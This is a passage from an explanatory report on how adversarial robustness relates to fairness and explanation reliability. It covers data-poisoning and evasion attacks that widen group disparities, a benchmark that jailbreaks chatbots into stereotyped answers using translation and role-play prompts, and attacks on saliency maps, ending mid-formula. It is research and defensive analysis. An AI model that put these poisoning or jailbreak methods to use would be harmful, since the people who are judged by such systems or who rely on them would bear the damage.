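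As in randomized smoothing, the defender estimates the averages from samples. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed about 300 runs per image. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they certified correct labels for about 60% of test images. The certificates covered changes of size up to 0.1, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and pixel values range from 0 to 1. The defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about nine percentage points.

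PixelDP's guarantee covers the pixels of an image submitted to the trained model, so it doesn't protect the people in the training data. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training procedure isn't differentially private for training records. Differentially private training doesn't necessarily provide PixelDP's guarantee either, so only experiments can show how it affects a model's robustness.

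Private training has a provable link with group fairness. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves that sufficiently similar classifiers have similar levels of group fairness, and uses this to bound the difference in fairness between a private model and its non-private counterpart. If the non-private model is very unfair, a private model close to it will be unfair too.

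### Group fairness and robustness are independent

Group fairness compares averages over different people, so a model can satisfy it while treating similar individuals very differently. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a firm that interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but doesn't try to invite the best ones. Yurochkin and colleagues found a milder case in a model that predicts income. A method designed for group fairness narrowed the gaps between groups, but the share of people whose prediction stayed the same when "husband" and "wife" were swapped fell from 84.8% to 80.7%.

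Individual fairness doesn't guarantee group fairness either. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest demographic parity difference individual fairness allows equals the earthmover distance between the groups, if no two people are more than 1 apart and L = 1. For groups of equal size, this is the smallest possible average distance between partners when each member of one group is paired with a different member of the other. If this distance is 0.18, an individually fair lender's approval rates can differ by up to 18 percentage points between the groups.

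Group fairness and adversarial robustness are logically independent, meaning that a model can have both, either one or neither. An invented lender can show all four cases. It has two groups of applicants, A and B, of equal size, and knows three things about each applicant:

- Their group, which an attacker cannot alter.
- Their verified repayment record, which an attacker cannot alter either. It is good for half of each group.
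- A self-reported number, which an attacker can move by up to 0.1. It is 0.45 for half of each group and 0.55 for the other half, whatever their repayment record.

| The lender approves applicants if | Decisions an attacker can flip | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their repayment record is good | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | Robust and fair |
| They belong to group A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 points | Robust and unfair |
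| Their number is at least 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | Fragile and fair |
| Their number is at least 0.5 (group A) or 0.6 (group B) | 75% | 50% | 0% | 50 points | Fragile and unfair |

The equal opportunity differences match the gaps in the table if the applicants with good records are exactly those who would repay, but in general neither measure determines the other.

The rule that approves only group A is perfectly robust and as unfair as possible, because it depends only on group membership, which no attacker can change. It is also wrong about half of the applicants. But if everyone in group A would repay and nobody in group B would, the same rule would have a robust error of zero and still have a gap of 100 points between the groups' approval rates.

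These examples show only what is possible, so robustness and fairness could still tend to occur together in practice. Robustness also limits how much an attacker can change the gap. Under the rule that approves anyone whose number is at least 0.5, however, an attacker could get all of group A approved and all of group B rejected by raising the numbers in group A and lowering those in group B.

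## Can an attacker make a fair model unfair?

In experiments, attackers have made some models base their decisions almost entirely on gender. The most extreme cases took heavy tampering and reduced accuracy so much that a developer would probably have noticed. Smaller attacks, which are harder to spot, have widened the gaps between groups by several percentage points.

### How poisoned records move a decision boundary

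A simple classifier divides its training data with a boundary. In lending, for example, applicants predicted to repay fall on one side and those predicted to default fall on the other. Training puts the boundary where it best fits the records, so anyone who can add false records can move it.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an early attack that does this to harm one group. The attacker takes a real record, flips its label, and adjusts its other details step by step to increase the following quantity in the model that results from training on it:

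average loss on disadvantaged people, all labelled "favourable" + average loss on advantaged people, all labelled "unfavourable"

These labels are the opposite of the decisions the attacker wants, so the loss is high when the model rejects disadvantaged people and approves advantaged ones. In a two-dimensional example, the poison tilted the boundary only slightly, but this put some disadvantaged people on the unfavourable side and some advantaged people on the favourable side.

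The attack also increased disparities on COMPAS, a dataset of offenders in Broward County, Florida, which researchers use to predict who will be rearrested within two years. The attacker didn't need access to the model, because poison designed against a substitute model trained on similar data also worked. Above about 20%, though, this poison had erratic effects and sometimes reduced accuracy enough to reveal the attack. Poison designed for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, had less effect on decision trees.

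*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simpler method, the anchoring attack. The attacker picks a disadvantaged person with a favourable label and adds near-copies of that person's record with unfavourable labels. The attacker does the reverse for an advantaged person with an unfavourable label. The model learns to reject people like the first and approve people like the second. The paper's other method, the influence attack, uses gradients to strengthen the statistical link between group membership and the model's decisions. It was the most effective at widening gender gaps across German credit records, a drug-use survey and COMPAS. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy did so very well but affected fairness much less.

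### One poisoned record for every clean one

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, prove that poisoning can make one type of classifier as unfair as possible. Naive Bayes chooses whichever label y has the higher score:

score(y) = P(y) · P(group | y) · P(feature 1 | y) · P(feature 2 | y) · …

The attacker adds records to the training data in which everyone in the advantaged group has a favourable label and everyone in the disadvantaged group has an unfavourable one. The other features are random, and the two labels end up equally common. As the number of poisoned records grows, the other features stop helping to predict the label, and group membership becomes decisive. With enough of these records, the classifier approves everyone in the advantaged group and nobody in the disadvantaged group.

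The theorem doesn't give the amount of poisoned data needed. In an invented dataset of 1,000 records, half have favourable labels, and the advantaged group makes up 60% of those and 40% of the rest. Belonging to that group therefore favours approval by 1.5 to 1. Adding 100 poisoned records raises this ratio to only 1.75 to 1, while adding 1,000 raises it to 4 to 1 and adding 10,000 raises it to 26.5 to 1.

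Chan and Tong's practical attack aims to make each added record have more effect. It trains a stand-in model, finds real people whose predictions don't yet match their group, and adds copies of their records with labels that do match. Then it retrains and repeats. Chan and Tong tested the attack on the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues, again using gender, against four types of classifier. In their main results, the attacker adds as many poisoned records as there were clean ones. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, then the change in the demographic parity difference, in percentage points.

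| Classifier | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 / +27.3 | −40.5 / +77.6 | −41.9 / +77.6 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5 / +78.2 | −24.4 / +78.7 | −28.1 / +76.8 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 / +63.7 | −20.5 / +57.5 | −30.6 / +77.5 |
| K-nearest neighbours | −18.5 / +15.2 | −24.9 / +67.2 | −4.4 / +11.4 |

Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy, but accuracy fell by more than 18 points in eleven of the twelve cases. A developer who tested the new model on clean data would probably reject it without looking at fairness. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because a model that decides by gender alone ignores everything else that predicts the outcome. The classifiers also received gender as an input. Without it, the attacker would have had to use features that correlate with gender.

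The same comparison includes a version of the anchoring attack chosen to preserve accuracy. With the same amount of poisoned data, it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on COMPAS by only 0.3 points but widened the demographic parity difference by 15.5 points. Against decision trees on COMPAS, however, the anchoring attacks slightly narrowed the difference.

### What smaller amounts of poison achieve

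Few attackers could supply half of a training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) tested smaller attacks, with poisoned records equal to between 2.5% and 15% of the clean data. In their main COMPAS experiments, they added 211 poisoned records to 2,111 clean ones and measured the gaps between Black and white defendants. The models were support vector machines, another type of classifier, trained under a fairness constraint.

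Their most effective attack on fairness changed one yes-or-no feature in each candidate record, then selected the records that would widen the gap most. In one setting, it increased the equalized odds gap, the larger of the differences between the groups' error rates, from 10.8 to 19.5 points, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.8%. When the constraint was on demographic parity instead, the gap grew from 17.5 to 24.6 points. Accuracy hardly changed in that case, falling from 88.7% to 88.3%, so someone monitoring only accuracy would have no reason to investigate.

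With 2.5% poison, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 9 points. This isn't strong evidence that so little poison is harmless, because the attack in this test was weighted mostly toward reducing accuracy. With 15% poison, the gap was between 11 and 14 points.

In these experiments, the attacker had access to the training data and knew the fairness constraint. The test records also came from the 60% of the data that were easiest for an initial model, so the accuracy figures are inflated and the effect on harder cases is unclear.

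### Changing inputs instead of training data

An evasion attack can aim to increase group disparity without changing the training data. *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) does this by adapting projected gradient descent, the step-by-step attack used in adversarial training. The attacker alters inputs to raise the model's scores for the advantaged group and lower them for the disadvantaged group.

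They tried this on a model that predicts gender from CelebA, a dataset of celebrities' faces. Without an attack, the model's true positive rates for young and old people differed by 3 percentage points. Under an attack with a perturbation limit of 0.1, they differed by 86 points.

Only some of these changes make the model less accurate. Lowering a disadvantaged applicant's score may cause an error if the applicant would repay, but it may correct one if the applicant would default. The model used by the lender at the start of the report judged 83% of applicants correctly. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, approving all of A and none of B would still be correct for 60% of applicants, even though the groups' approval rates would differ by 100 percentage points.

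Chai and Wang tried three standard methods of training for fairness on ordinary inputs, but the models' fairness gaps still grew sharply under attack. Adversarial training helped, even when it was designed only to protect accuracy.

The attacker's main obstacle is access. This attack changes the inputs of whole groups in opposite directions, but an applicant can usually alter only their own details. It would be more feasible for someone who controls a camera feed or a data source that supplies many applicants' records.

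### Drawing biased answers from language models

Any user can try to bring out bias in a language model by rewording a request. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models* (Cantini, Orsino and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset called CLEAR-Bias to measure how well this works. Its 200 basic prompts cover ten categories of bias, such as age, religion, and combinations of gender and ethnicity. Each prompt asks the model to choose between two groups or complete a sentence about them. Seven jailbreak techniques, with three variants each, turn these into another 4,200 prompts.

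Another language model, DeepSeek V3, judged whether each answer was stereotyped, counter-stereotyped, unbiased or a refusal. It had classified 87% of a set of hand-labelled examples correctly. The safety score for each category is the average of two numbers:

- The share of answers that were unbiased or refusals.
- One minus the difference between the shares of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers.

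A model that always refuses would therefore score 1, and one that always gives stereotyped answers would score 0. The researchers attacked only the categories in which a model had scored at least 0.5. The "after" scores below use the most damaging attack in each of those categories and the original scores in the others. The last column is the average effect of all the attacks on the categories they targeted.

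| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Average effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | −9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.16 | −37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.57 | 0.27 | −34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | −10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.39 | +13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.31 | −17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −45% |

Gemma 2 27B had almost the best score before the attacks and the worst afterwards, so the ordinary test predicted its behaviour under attack poorly. Translating prompts into less widely spoken languages was the most effective attack overall, reducing safety by 34% on average. Asking the model to play a role reduced it by only 4%.

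The worst-attack scores probably exaggerate the damage somewhat. Each category has only 20 basic prompts, so scores vary by chance, and picking the lowest of several noisy scores gives a low number even if the attacks do nothing. But a real attacker can also pick whichever technique works best. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average attack made its answers safer, but its final score still fell.

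Newer models were usually less biased on the basic prompts, but some were easier to manipulate. For example, attacks improved the safety of the older Gemma 7B by 11% on average. Cantini and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. GPT-4o, however, was less vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. More recent work includes *JUBAKU* (2026), an adversarial benchmark of culturally specific stereotypes in Japanese models, and *DeepBias* (2026), which adaptively probes models that handle both images and text.

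### Who would attack fairness?

Solans and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a developer who deliberately selects discriminatory training data, or a minority of malicious respondents to an online survey that supplies the data. Mehrabi and colleagues add people who would profit from biased loan decisions, and opponents of a government agency who want its model to look unfair. These scenarios are plausible, but neither paper offers evidence that any of them has happened.

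Deliberate poisoning of a lender's model is probably rare. The attacker would need to insert false repayment histories, which is difficult for an outsider. An insider could do it, but might find it easier to change the approval threshold for one group, although poisoning has the advantage of looking like accidental errors in the data. Real errors can have similar effects, such as when annotators consistently mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour, so checking the data is worthwhile even if nobody is attacking.

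An attacker can get access more easily in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, because any participant can send in harmful updates. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites an attack that increased disparity by up to 90% and that an existing fairness method failed to contain.

Biased answers from chatbots are much easier to obtain. Cantini and colleagues spent about $35 on access to the commercial and larger models for their entire evaluation. But a user who tricks a chatbot into repeating a stereotype may be the only person who sees it. The harm is greater if the user publishes the answer, or if the manipulated model helps make decisions about other people, which CLEAR-Bias doesn't test.

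### Would monitoring by group catch it?

Chan and Tong recommend monitoring fairness, and a developer who compared approval rates by gender could hardly miss a gap of 77 points. They didn't test how well monitoring detects smaller attacks, where sample size matters. Suppose a developer has 528 test records, as Van and colleagues did for COMPAS, split evenly between two groups with approval rates near 50%. Chance could easily shift the measured gap by 8 points in either direction, which is more than the 7-point increase in demographic parity difference caused by Van and colleagues' attack. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 2 points. Comparing the old and new models on the same people would also make a change easier to detect.

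The test data must be clean as well. Chan and Tong's attacker labels every poisoned record according to its group, so a model that decides by group alone gets all of them right. If half of the lender's test records were poisoned, such a model would appear 80% accurate, close to the original 83%, although it was right about only 60% of real applicants. The demographic parity difference would still be 100 points, because it depends on the model's decisions, not the labels.

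Monitoring works only for groups the developer records and checks. An attacker who knows that a lender compares men with women could target older applicants, or women from one ethnic group. To catch evasion attacks, the lender would also need to monitor live decisions, and some applicants would be harmed before a gap became visible. If an attacker wants to discredit a government agency, publishing the gap may achieve that, unless the agency can show that someone tampered with its data.

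## Does making a model robust make it less fair, or the reverse?

Both can happen. Adversarial training has widened accuracy gaps between image classes, and fairness constraints have made some models easier to attack. But the strongest evidence concerns classes such as "cat" and "automobile", and results for groups of people are more mixed.

### Cats and automobiles

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) called this the "robust fairness" problem. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of photographs in its ten classes. Their adversarially trained network correctly labelled 93% of unaltered automobile images and 67% of those under a PGD attack. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%.

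An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified about 98% of automobiles and 89% of cats correctly, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 5 points on automobiles and about 24 on cats. Under attack, however, the ordinary network misclassified every image. Adversarial training made the network more robust on cats too, but by much less than on automobiles. The ordinary network's accuracy under attack was equal across classes only because it was zero for all of them, so a small gap between classes has little value by itself.

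Xu and colleagues found similar disparities with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), with a different limit on the attacker's changes, and with randomized smoothing.

### Why the boundary moves toward the harder class

Adversarial training usually lowers average accuracy, but Xu and colleagues used a small example to show that this general decline does not fully explain why hard classes lose the most accuracy.

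Two classes of points on a plane are each normally distributed. The easy class is centred on (−2, −2) with a variance of 1 in each direction. The hard class is centred on (2, 2) and is more spread out, with a variance of 2 in each direction. An attacker can move each coordinate of a point by up to ε = 0.5.

The best straight boundary depends only on the sum of a point's two coordinates. This sum averages −4 in the easy class, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and 4 in the hard class, with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that makes the fewest errors on untouched points is where the sum is −0.56, closer to the easy class's centre because that class is less spread out. It misclassifies 0.76% of easy points and 1.12% of hard ones.

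The attacker can move both coordinates toward the boundary, changing their sum by 1, so minimising robust error is like minimising ordinary error with the centres at −3 and 3. The attack reduces the easy class's margin by 0.71 standard deviations but the hard class's by only 0.5. Keeping total error low therefore requires moving the boundary toward the hard class, to −0.35, which restores some of the easy class's margin. On unattacked points, the error rate falls to 0.50% for the easy class and rises to 1.48% for the hard class.

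The average error rate rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the wider gap. Xu and colleagues proved that the boundary moves in this direction for any two clouds of this kind with unequal spread, if ε is too small to bring the centres together. But the example explains only the direction of the change, not its size, since its gap grows by about 0.6 points, while the gap between cats and automobiles grew by about 19.

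### Are more robust models more unequal?

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) evaluated 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For each image, it calculated a lower bound on the change needed to alter the model's prediction, based on the gap between the model's confidence in the true label and its confidence in the most likely wrong label. It then averaged these bounds within each class.

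Cat was the lowest-scoring class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dog was the lowest in the other four. The models were trained with many different methods, so the cause is probably in the images. Cats and dogs look alike, while few other classes resemble an automobile. Models with higher overall scores also tended to have wider gaps between their best and worst classes, which Shah and colleagues describe as a tension between robustness and fairness.

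Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap had class scores between 0.05 and 0.16. Another model had a gap almost three times as large, but it scored 0.34 on cats, its worst class, so it protected cats better than the first model protected any class. In general, models with high overall scores did better on their worst class and usually had lower relative inequality.

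The gap also depends on how confident a model generally is. The CIFAR-10 models with the smallest and largest gaps had almost the same accuracy under attack, 74% and 73%, but their overall scores were 0.11 and 0.49. A model that gives all its answers with low confidence gets low scores for every class, and therefore a small gap. So the link between high scores and wide gaps is partly a product of the measure.

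A model can still have serious weaknesses that its average score doesn't show. Two of the five models for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, scored 0.000 on at least one class.

### Narrowing the gap between classes

Xu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Fair Robust Learning. It starts with an adversarially trained network, measures each class's errors on held-out images, and gives more weight in training to classes that do much worse than average. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the worst class's error rate on unperturbed images from 33.8% to 22.5%.

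Reweighting was less effective against attacks. Increasing the weight on adversarial failures for deer reduced those failures but caused more mistakes on untouched deer. Training the weak classes against larger perturbations worked better. Combining both techniques reduced the worst class's robust error from 82.7% to 69.5% but raised the average error on untouched images from 15.5% to 17.0%. On images of house numbers, the combination reduced both errors, so narrowing the gap between classes doesn't always reduce accuracy.

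Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, changed the labels instead. In distillation, the labels are the probabilities that a large "teacher" network assigns to each class, and a smaller "student" network learns to match them. More decisive labels influence training more strongly, so the method makes them more decisive for classes on which the student does badly and less decisive for the others.

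The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training method | Average accuracy, untouched | Average accuracy, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 82.3% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary robust distillation | 82.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| Distillation with adjusted labels | 83.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

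Adjusting the labels improved the worst class by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy under attack by one point. The method also requires training a robust teacher first. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under attack in the weakest 10 of the 100 classes only from 3.7% to 5.6%. Shah and colleagues list several newer methods, including one from 2025 that penalises the pattern of confusions between classes under attack.

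### Classes are not protected groups

None of these results shows that adversarial training discriminates against anyone, because they compare classes rather than protected groups. A class, such as "cat", is an answer the model can give, while members of a protected group, such as women or older people, may receive any of the answers. In lending, for example, the classes are "would repay" and "would default", and both contain men and women.

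The lender at the start of the report wrongly rejects 20% of applicants who would repay and wrongly approves 14% of those who would default, a 6-point gap between the two classes' error rates. Its approval rates for groups A and B differ by 18 points. Equalising the error rates of the two classes wouldn't necessarily bring the approval rates closer together.

Gaps between classes matter for safety, for example if a car recognises pedestrians less reliably than traffic signs. They can also cause gaps between groups if one group contains more people from the harder class. Measuring whether this happens requires data about people.

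### What adversarial training did to men and women

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, made such measurements. They used Adult Income, a standard dataset with 45,222 complete records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models didn't receive the person's gender, which the data record only as male or female. The attacker aimed only to cause wrong predictions, and could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

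The table shows results for logistic regression, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else, so guessing scores 50%. The parity gap is the demographic parity difference, counting a high-income prediction as favourable. The last column gives the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners that the model identifies.

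| Training | Balanced accuracy, untouched / attacked | Parity gap in points, untouched / attacked | True positive rate on untouched data, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% / 64.1% | 18.95 / 23.85 | 61.6% / 49.4% |
| Adversarial | 74.0% / 71.9% | 18.48 / 19.18 | 57.6% / 40.2% |
| Adversarial with a parity budget | 69.1% / 67.3% | 9.13 / 9.17 | 41.8% / 44.8% |

The attack widened the ordinary model's parity gap by 4.9 points, even though it did not use gender. It overturned 19% of the model's correct predictions about men and 6% of those about women, probably because more men were close to the threshold.

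Adversarial training removed 85.7% of this growth. But it left the gap on untouched data near 18.5 points, because it trains a model to keep its predictions stable whether or not they favour one group.

By another definition of fairness, adversarial training made the model less fair. The share of high-earning women it identified fell by 9 points, compared with 4 for men, so the gap between them, called the equal opportunity difference, grew from 12.2 to 17.3 points. A developer who checked only demographic parity would have missed this. In a neural network that Rivas and Frank also tested, the difference grew only from 8.0 to 8.7 points. They cite an earlier experiment on the same data in which adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalized odds.

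### Halving the gap and reversing another

To reduce the parity gap, Rivas and Frank added a "budget" to adversarial training that limits the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on attacked training examples. A budget of 0.015 allows the averages to differ by up to about 12 percentage points, the square root of 0.015. Training penalises violations more heavily if they persist. Because the limit applies to probabilities, it doesn't guarantee any particular gap in the final decisions.

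For logistic regression, this budget cut the parity gap under attack by 52% compared with adversarial training alone. Balanced accuracy under attack fell by 4.6 points but was still 3.2 points higher than with ordinary training. On untouched data, balanced accuracy was 7.3 points lower than with ordinary training, which is hard to justify if attacks are rare.

Most of the improvement in parity came from predicting high income for fewer men. The share of men predicted to have high income fell from 24.9% to 16.5%, while the share of women rose only from 6.4% to 7.3%. The model now missed so many high-earning men that women had the higher true positive rate. With the tightest budget, 0.005, the parity gap under attack almost disappeared, but women's true positive rate was about 20 points higher than men's and balanced accuracy was only 59%.

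Rivas and Frank's theorem explains how the two measures can move so differently. For groups 0 and 1, let π be the share of people who merit a favourable decision, TPR the approval rate among them, and FPR the approval rate among everyone else. Then

parity gap = π₀(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − π₀)(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (π₀ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁)

For the lender at the start of the report, the terms are 0, 4 and 14 points, which add up to the 18-point gap. The last term comes from the difference between the groups in the share of applicants who would repay, and it is positive for any model that does better than chance on group B.

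The published rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the income data are high earners. This difference accounts for about half of the ordinary model's parity gap. To bring the gap to zero, a useful model would have to favour women in at least one of the other two terms.

The theorem also shows that a model with a parity gap of zero can have any equal opportunity difference. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. A lender that approves only the people who would repay in group A, and only the people who would not repay in group B, approves 50% of both groups. Among people who would repay, it approves everyone in A and nobody in B.

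Under the theorem, a reversal occurs when the disadvantaged group's true positive rate gains more on the other group's than the original difference between them. Here the original difference was 17.3 points and the relative gain was 20.3. The developer has to measure these rates before applying the condition, so it can't be used to predict which budget will cause a reversal.

The experiment has several limits:

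- It covers one dataset and three runs. With the 0.015 budget, the reversal under attack occurred in only two of the three runs for logistic regression.
- The attacker changes numbers in the model's input without keeping them consistent. For example, years of education can change while the recorded qualification stays the same.
- The attack used in training took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, although its stated limit was 0.3. A stronger training attack might have changed the groups' rates more.
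- There was no model with a parity budget but without adversarial training, so the results can't show whether combining the two goals costs more than pursuing fairness alone.

### Can fairness make a model easier to fool?

In *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied whether making a model fairer makes it less robust. They define fairness as accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. They argue that enforcing it can bring examples closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change is enough to alter the prediction.

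Their proof uses two bell-shaped clouds, as Xu and colleagues' does, and treats the two output classes as the protected groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), gives the formulas. Equal error rates require the boundary to be the same number of standard deviations from each class's centre. The fair boundary is therefore closer to the compact class than the ordinary boundary is, while the robust boundary is further from that class. This order holds as long as the attacker isn't too strong and the classes' spreads aren't too different.

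Applying this to Xu and colleagues' example gives the following results, along with a boundary that equalises errors under attack:

| Boundary | Position | Errors on untouched points, easy / hard | Errors under attack, easy / hard | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors on untouched points | −0.69 | 0.96% / 0.96% | 5.09% / 3.27% | 4.18% |
| Ordinary | −0.56 | 0.76% / 1.12% | 4.25% / 3.74% | 3.99% |
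| Equal errors under attack | −0.51 | 0.69% / 1.20% | 3.94% / 3.94% | 3.94% |
| Most robust | −0.35 | 0.50% / 1.48% | 3.06% / 4.68% | 3.87% |

Equalising errors on untouched points makes the classifier less robust, as Tran and colleagues' theorem implies, but equalising errors under attack makes it slightly more robust than the ordinary classifier. So in this example, whether fairness conflicts with robustness depends on which errors a developer wants to equalise, and the differences in average error are small either way.

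Tran and colleagues also tested neural networks on photographs of faces. In one task, they trained networks to predict a person's ethnicity, with a penalty for unequal losses across ethnicities. (They note that predicting such characteristics from faces is flawed and raises ethical concerns.) A stronger penalty reduced disparities but brought images closer to the decision boundary, according to a measure based on the network's confidence. Attacks overturned correct predictions at a rate up to 9% higher than for networks trained without the penalty.

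Changing the loss can reduce this effect. Standard losses keep growing as a misclassified example gets further from the boundary, so a few extreme examples can shift the boundary a lot. The "ramp loss" is capped at 1, which limits the influence of such examples. Fair networks trained with it made fewer errors on both unaltered and attacked images.

Rivas and Frank's results don't show the same loss of robustness. Under their strongest attack, 1.9% of correct predictions changed in the logistic regression model with the parity budget, compared with 2.4% in the model without it. Both models were adversarially trained, and Rivas and Frank define fairness differently from Tran and colleagues, so this doesn't refute Tran and colleagues' findings. But it does show that a fairness constraint doesn't always make a model's correct predictions easier to change.

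### Fairness constraints and poisoned data

The case against fairness constraints is stronger when an attacker can add training data. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) poisoned models that had to satisfy equalized odds, mainly to reduce their accuracy. Other attacks are designed to make a model unfair.

A fairness constraint gives a small group as much weight as a large one, so each record in the small group has more influence. The attack chose records that were hard to fit and would widen the gap between the groups' error rates. On COMPAS, a dataset of offenders in Florida, it mostly picked records from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. An unconstrained model largely ignored these records, but a constrained model had to equalise error rates on the poisoned data, which it did partly by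 making more mistakes about white defendants.

In the version below, the attacker added correctly labeled real records equal to 10% of the clean data. The gap is the larger of the two differences between the groups' error rates, measured on clean test data.

| Largest gap allowed in training | Test gap without poison | Test gap with poison |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 11 points | 29 points |
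| 1 point | 6 points | 37 points |
| 0 points | 7 points | 53 points |

All three constraints made the model fairer when the training data was clean, but less fair than having no constraint when the data was poisoned, and the strictest did the most damage. The constrained models could still look fair to a developer who checked only the training data, because that is where the constraint applies. Flipping labels as well made little difference.

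The figures may overstate what an attacker could do in practice, because Chang and colleagues removed unusually hard cases from the clean and test data but let the attacker use them. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the fairness constraint. However, the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times and found the same pattern on the income data, so chance is unlikely to explain the results.

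### When the goals conflict

Robustness and fairness are most likely to conflict when some groups are harder to classify than others and the developer wants equal error rates on unaltered data. Moving the decision boundary to help one group can then leave another group's examples closer to it, which makes them easier to attack. The conflict can be worse if the groups differ in size and outsiders can contribute training records. In that case, a developer could check the smallest subgroup's records by hand, since a few of them can have a large effect on a model trained under a fairness constraint.

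Robustness and fairness reinforce each other when an attack would widen the gap between groups. Adversarial training had this effect for the income model, but it left most of the existing gap in place. A developer who wants to reduce that gap has to make this a separate goal and compare each group's error rates with and without an attack.

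## Can explanations and confidence scores be trusted under attack?

Explanations and confidence scores can't be trusted on their own under attack, because an attacker can change both while the model's answer stays the same. People often look at one or the other before accepting an answer. A doctor might accept a diagnosis because the saliency map highlights a suspicious patch of tissue, and a lender might send only its model's low-confidence decisions to a human. A developer who monitors only the answers would miss the attack.

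### Changing the saliency map but not the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked the saliency maps used to explain a network's predictions on 512 ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack resembles projected gradient descent, but each step is chosen to change the saliency map instead of raising the loss. After 300 steps, the attacker kept the image whose map had changed most, considering only images that still got the original label.

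They tested three kinds of feature attribution: the simple gradient, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one) and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal activity on the two images). The attack greatly changed the attribution maps for all three but hardly changed the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

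Even random noise of the same size pushed out most of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, with fewer than 30% staying in the top 1,000 on average. That figure exaggerates the damage, because individual pixels can drop out of the top 1,000 while the highlighted region stays where it was. Random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, whereas the attacks moved the highlighted region.

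Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training images affected it most. They used a network that tells roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. After the attack, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from yellow flowers to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

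### Why curvature makes explanations unstable

A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so an attacker cannot manipulate its gradient explanation by changing the input. In a neural network, a small change δ to the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes an explanation most is often nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction most. An attacker can therefore move an image a long way in the first direction without changing the predicted label.

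*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the same weakness geometrically. If the network's output is the height of a hillside, the gradient explanation is the uphill direction. Someone who walks along a contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction may change. It hardly changes on an even slope, but it can change greatly within a few steps around a sharp spur.

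If the contour is a circle with a radius of 10, walking 1 unit along it turns the uphill direction by about 6 degrees. If the radius is 0.5, the same walk turns it by about 115 degrees. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so it is 0.1 for the first circle and 2 for the second.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how much the explanation can change between two nearby images, p and p₀, that give the same output:

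‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

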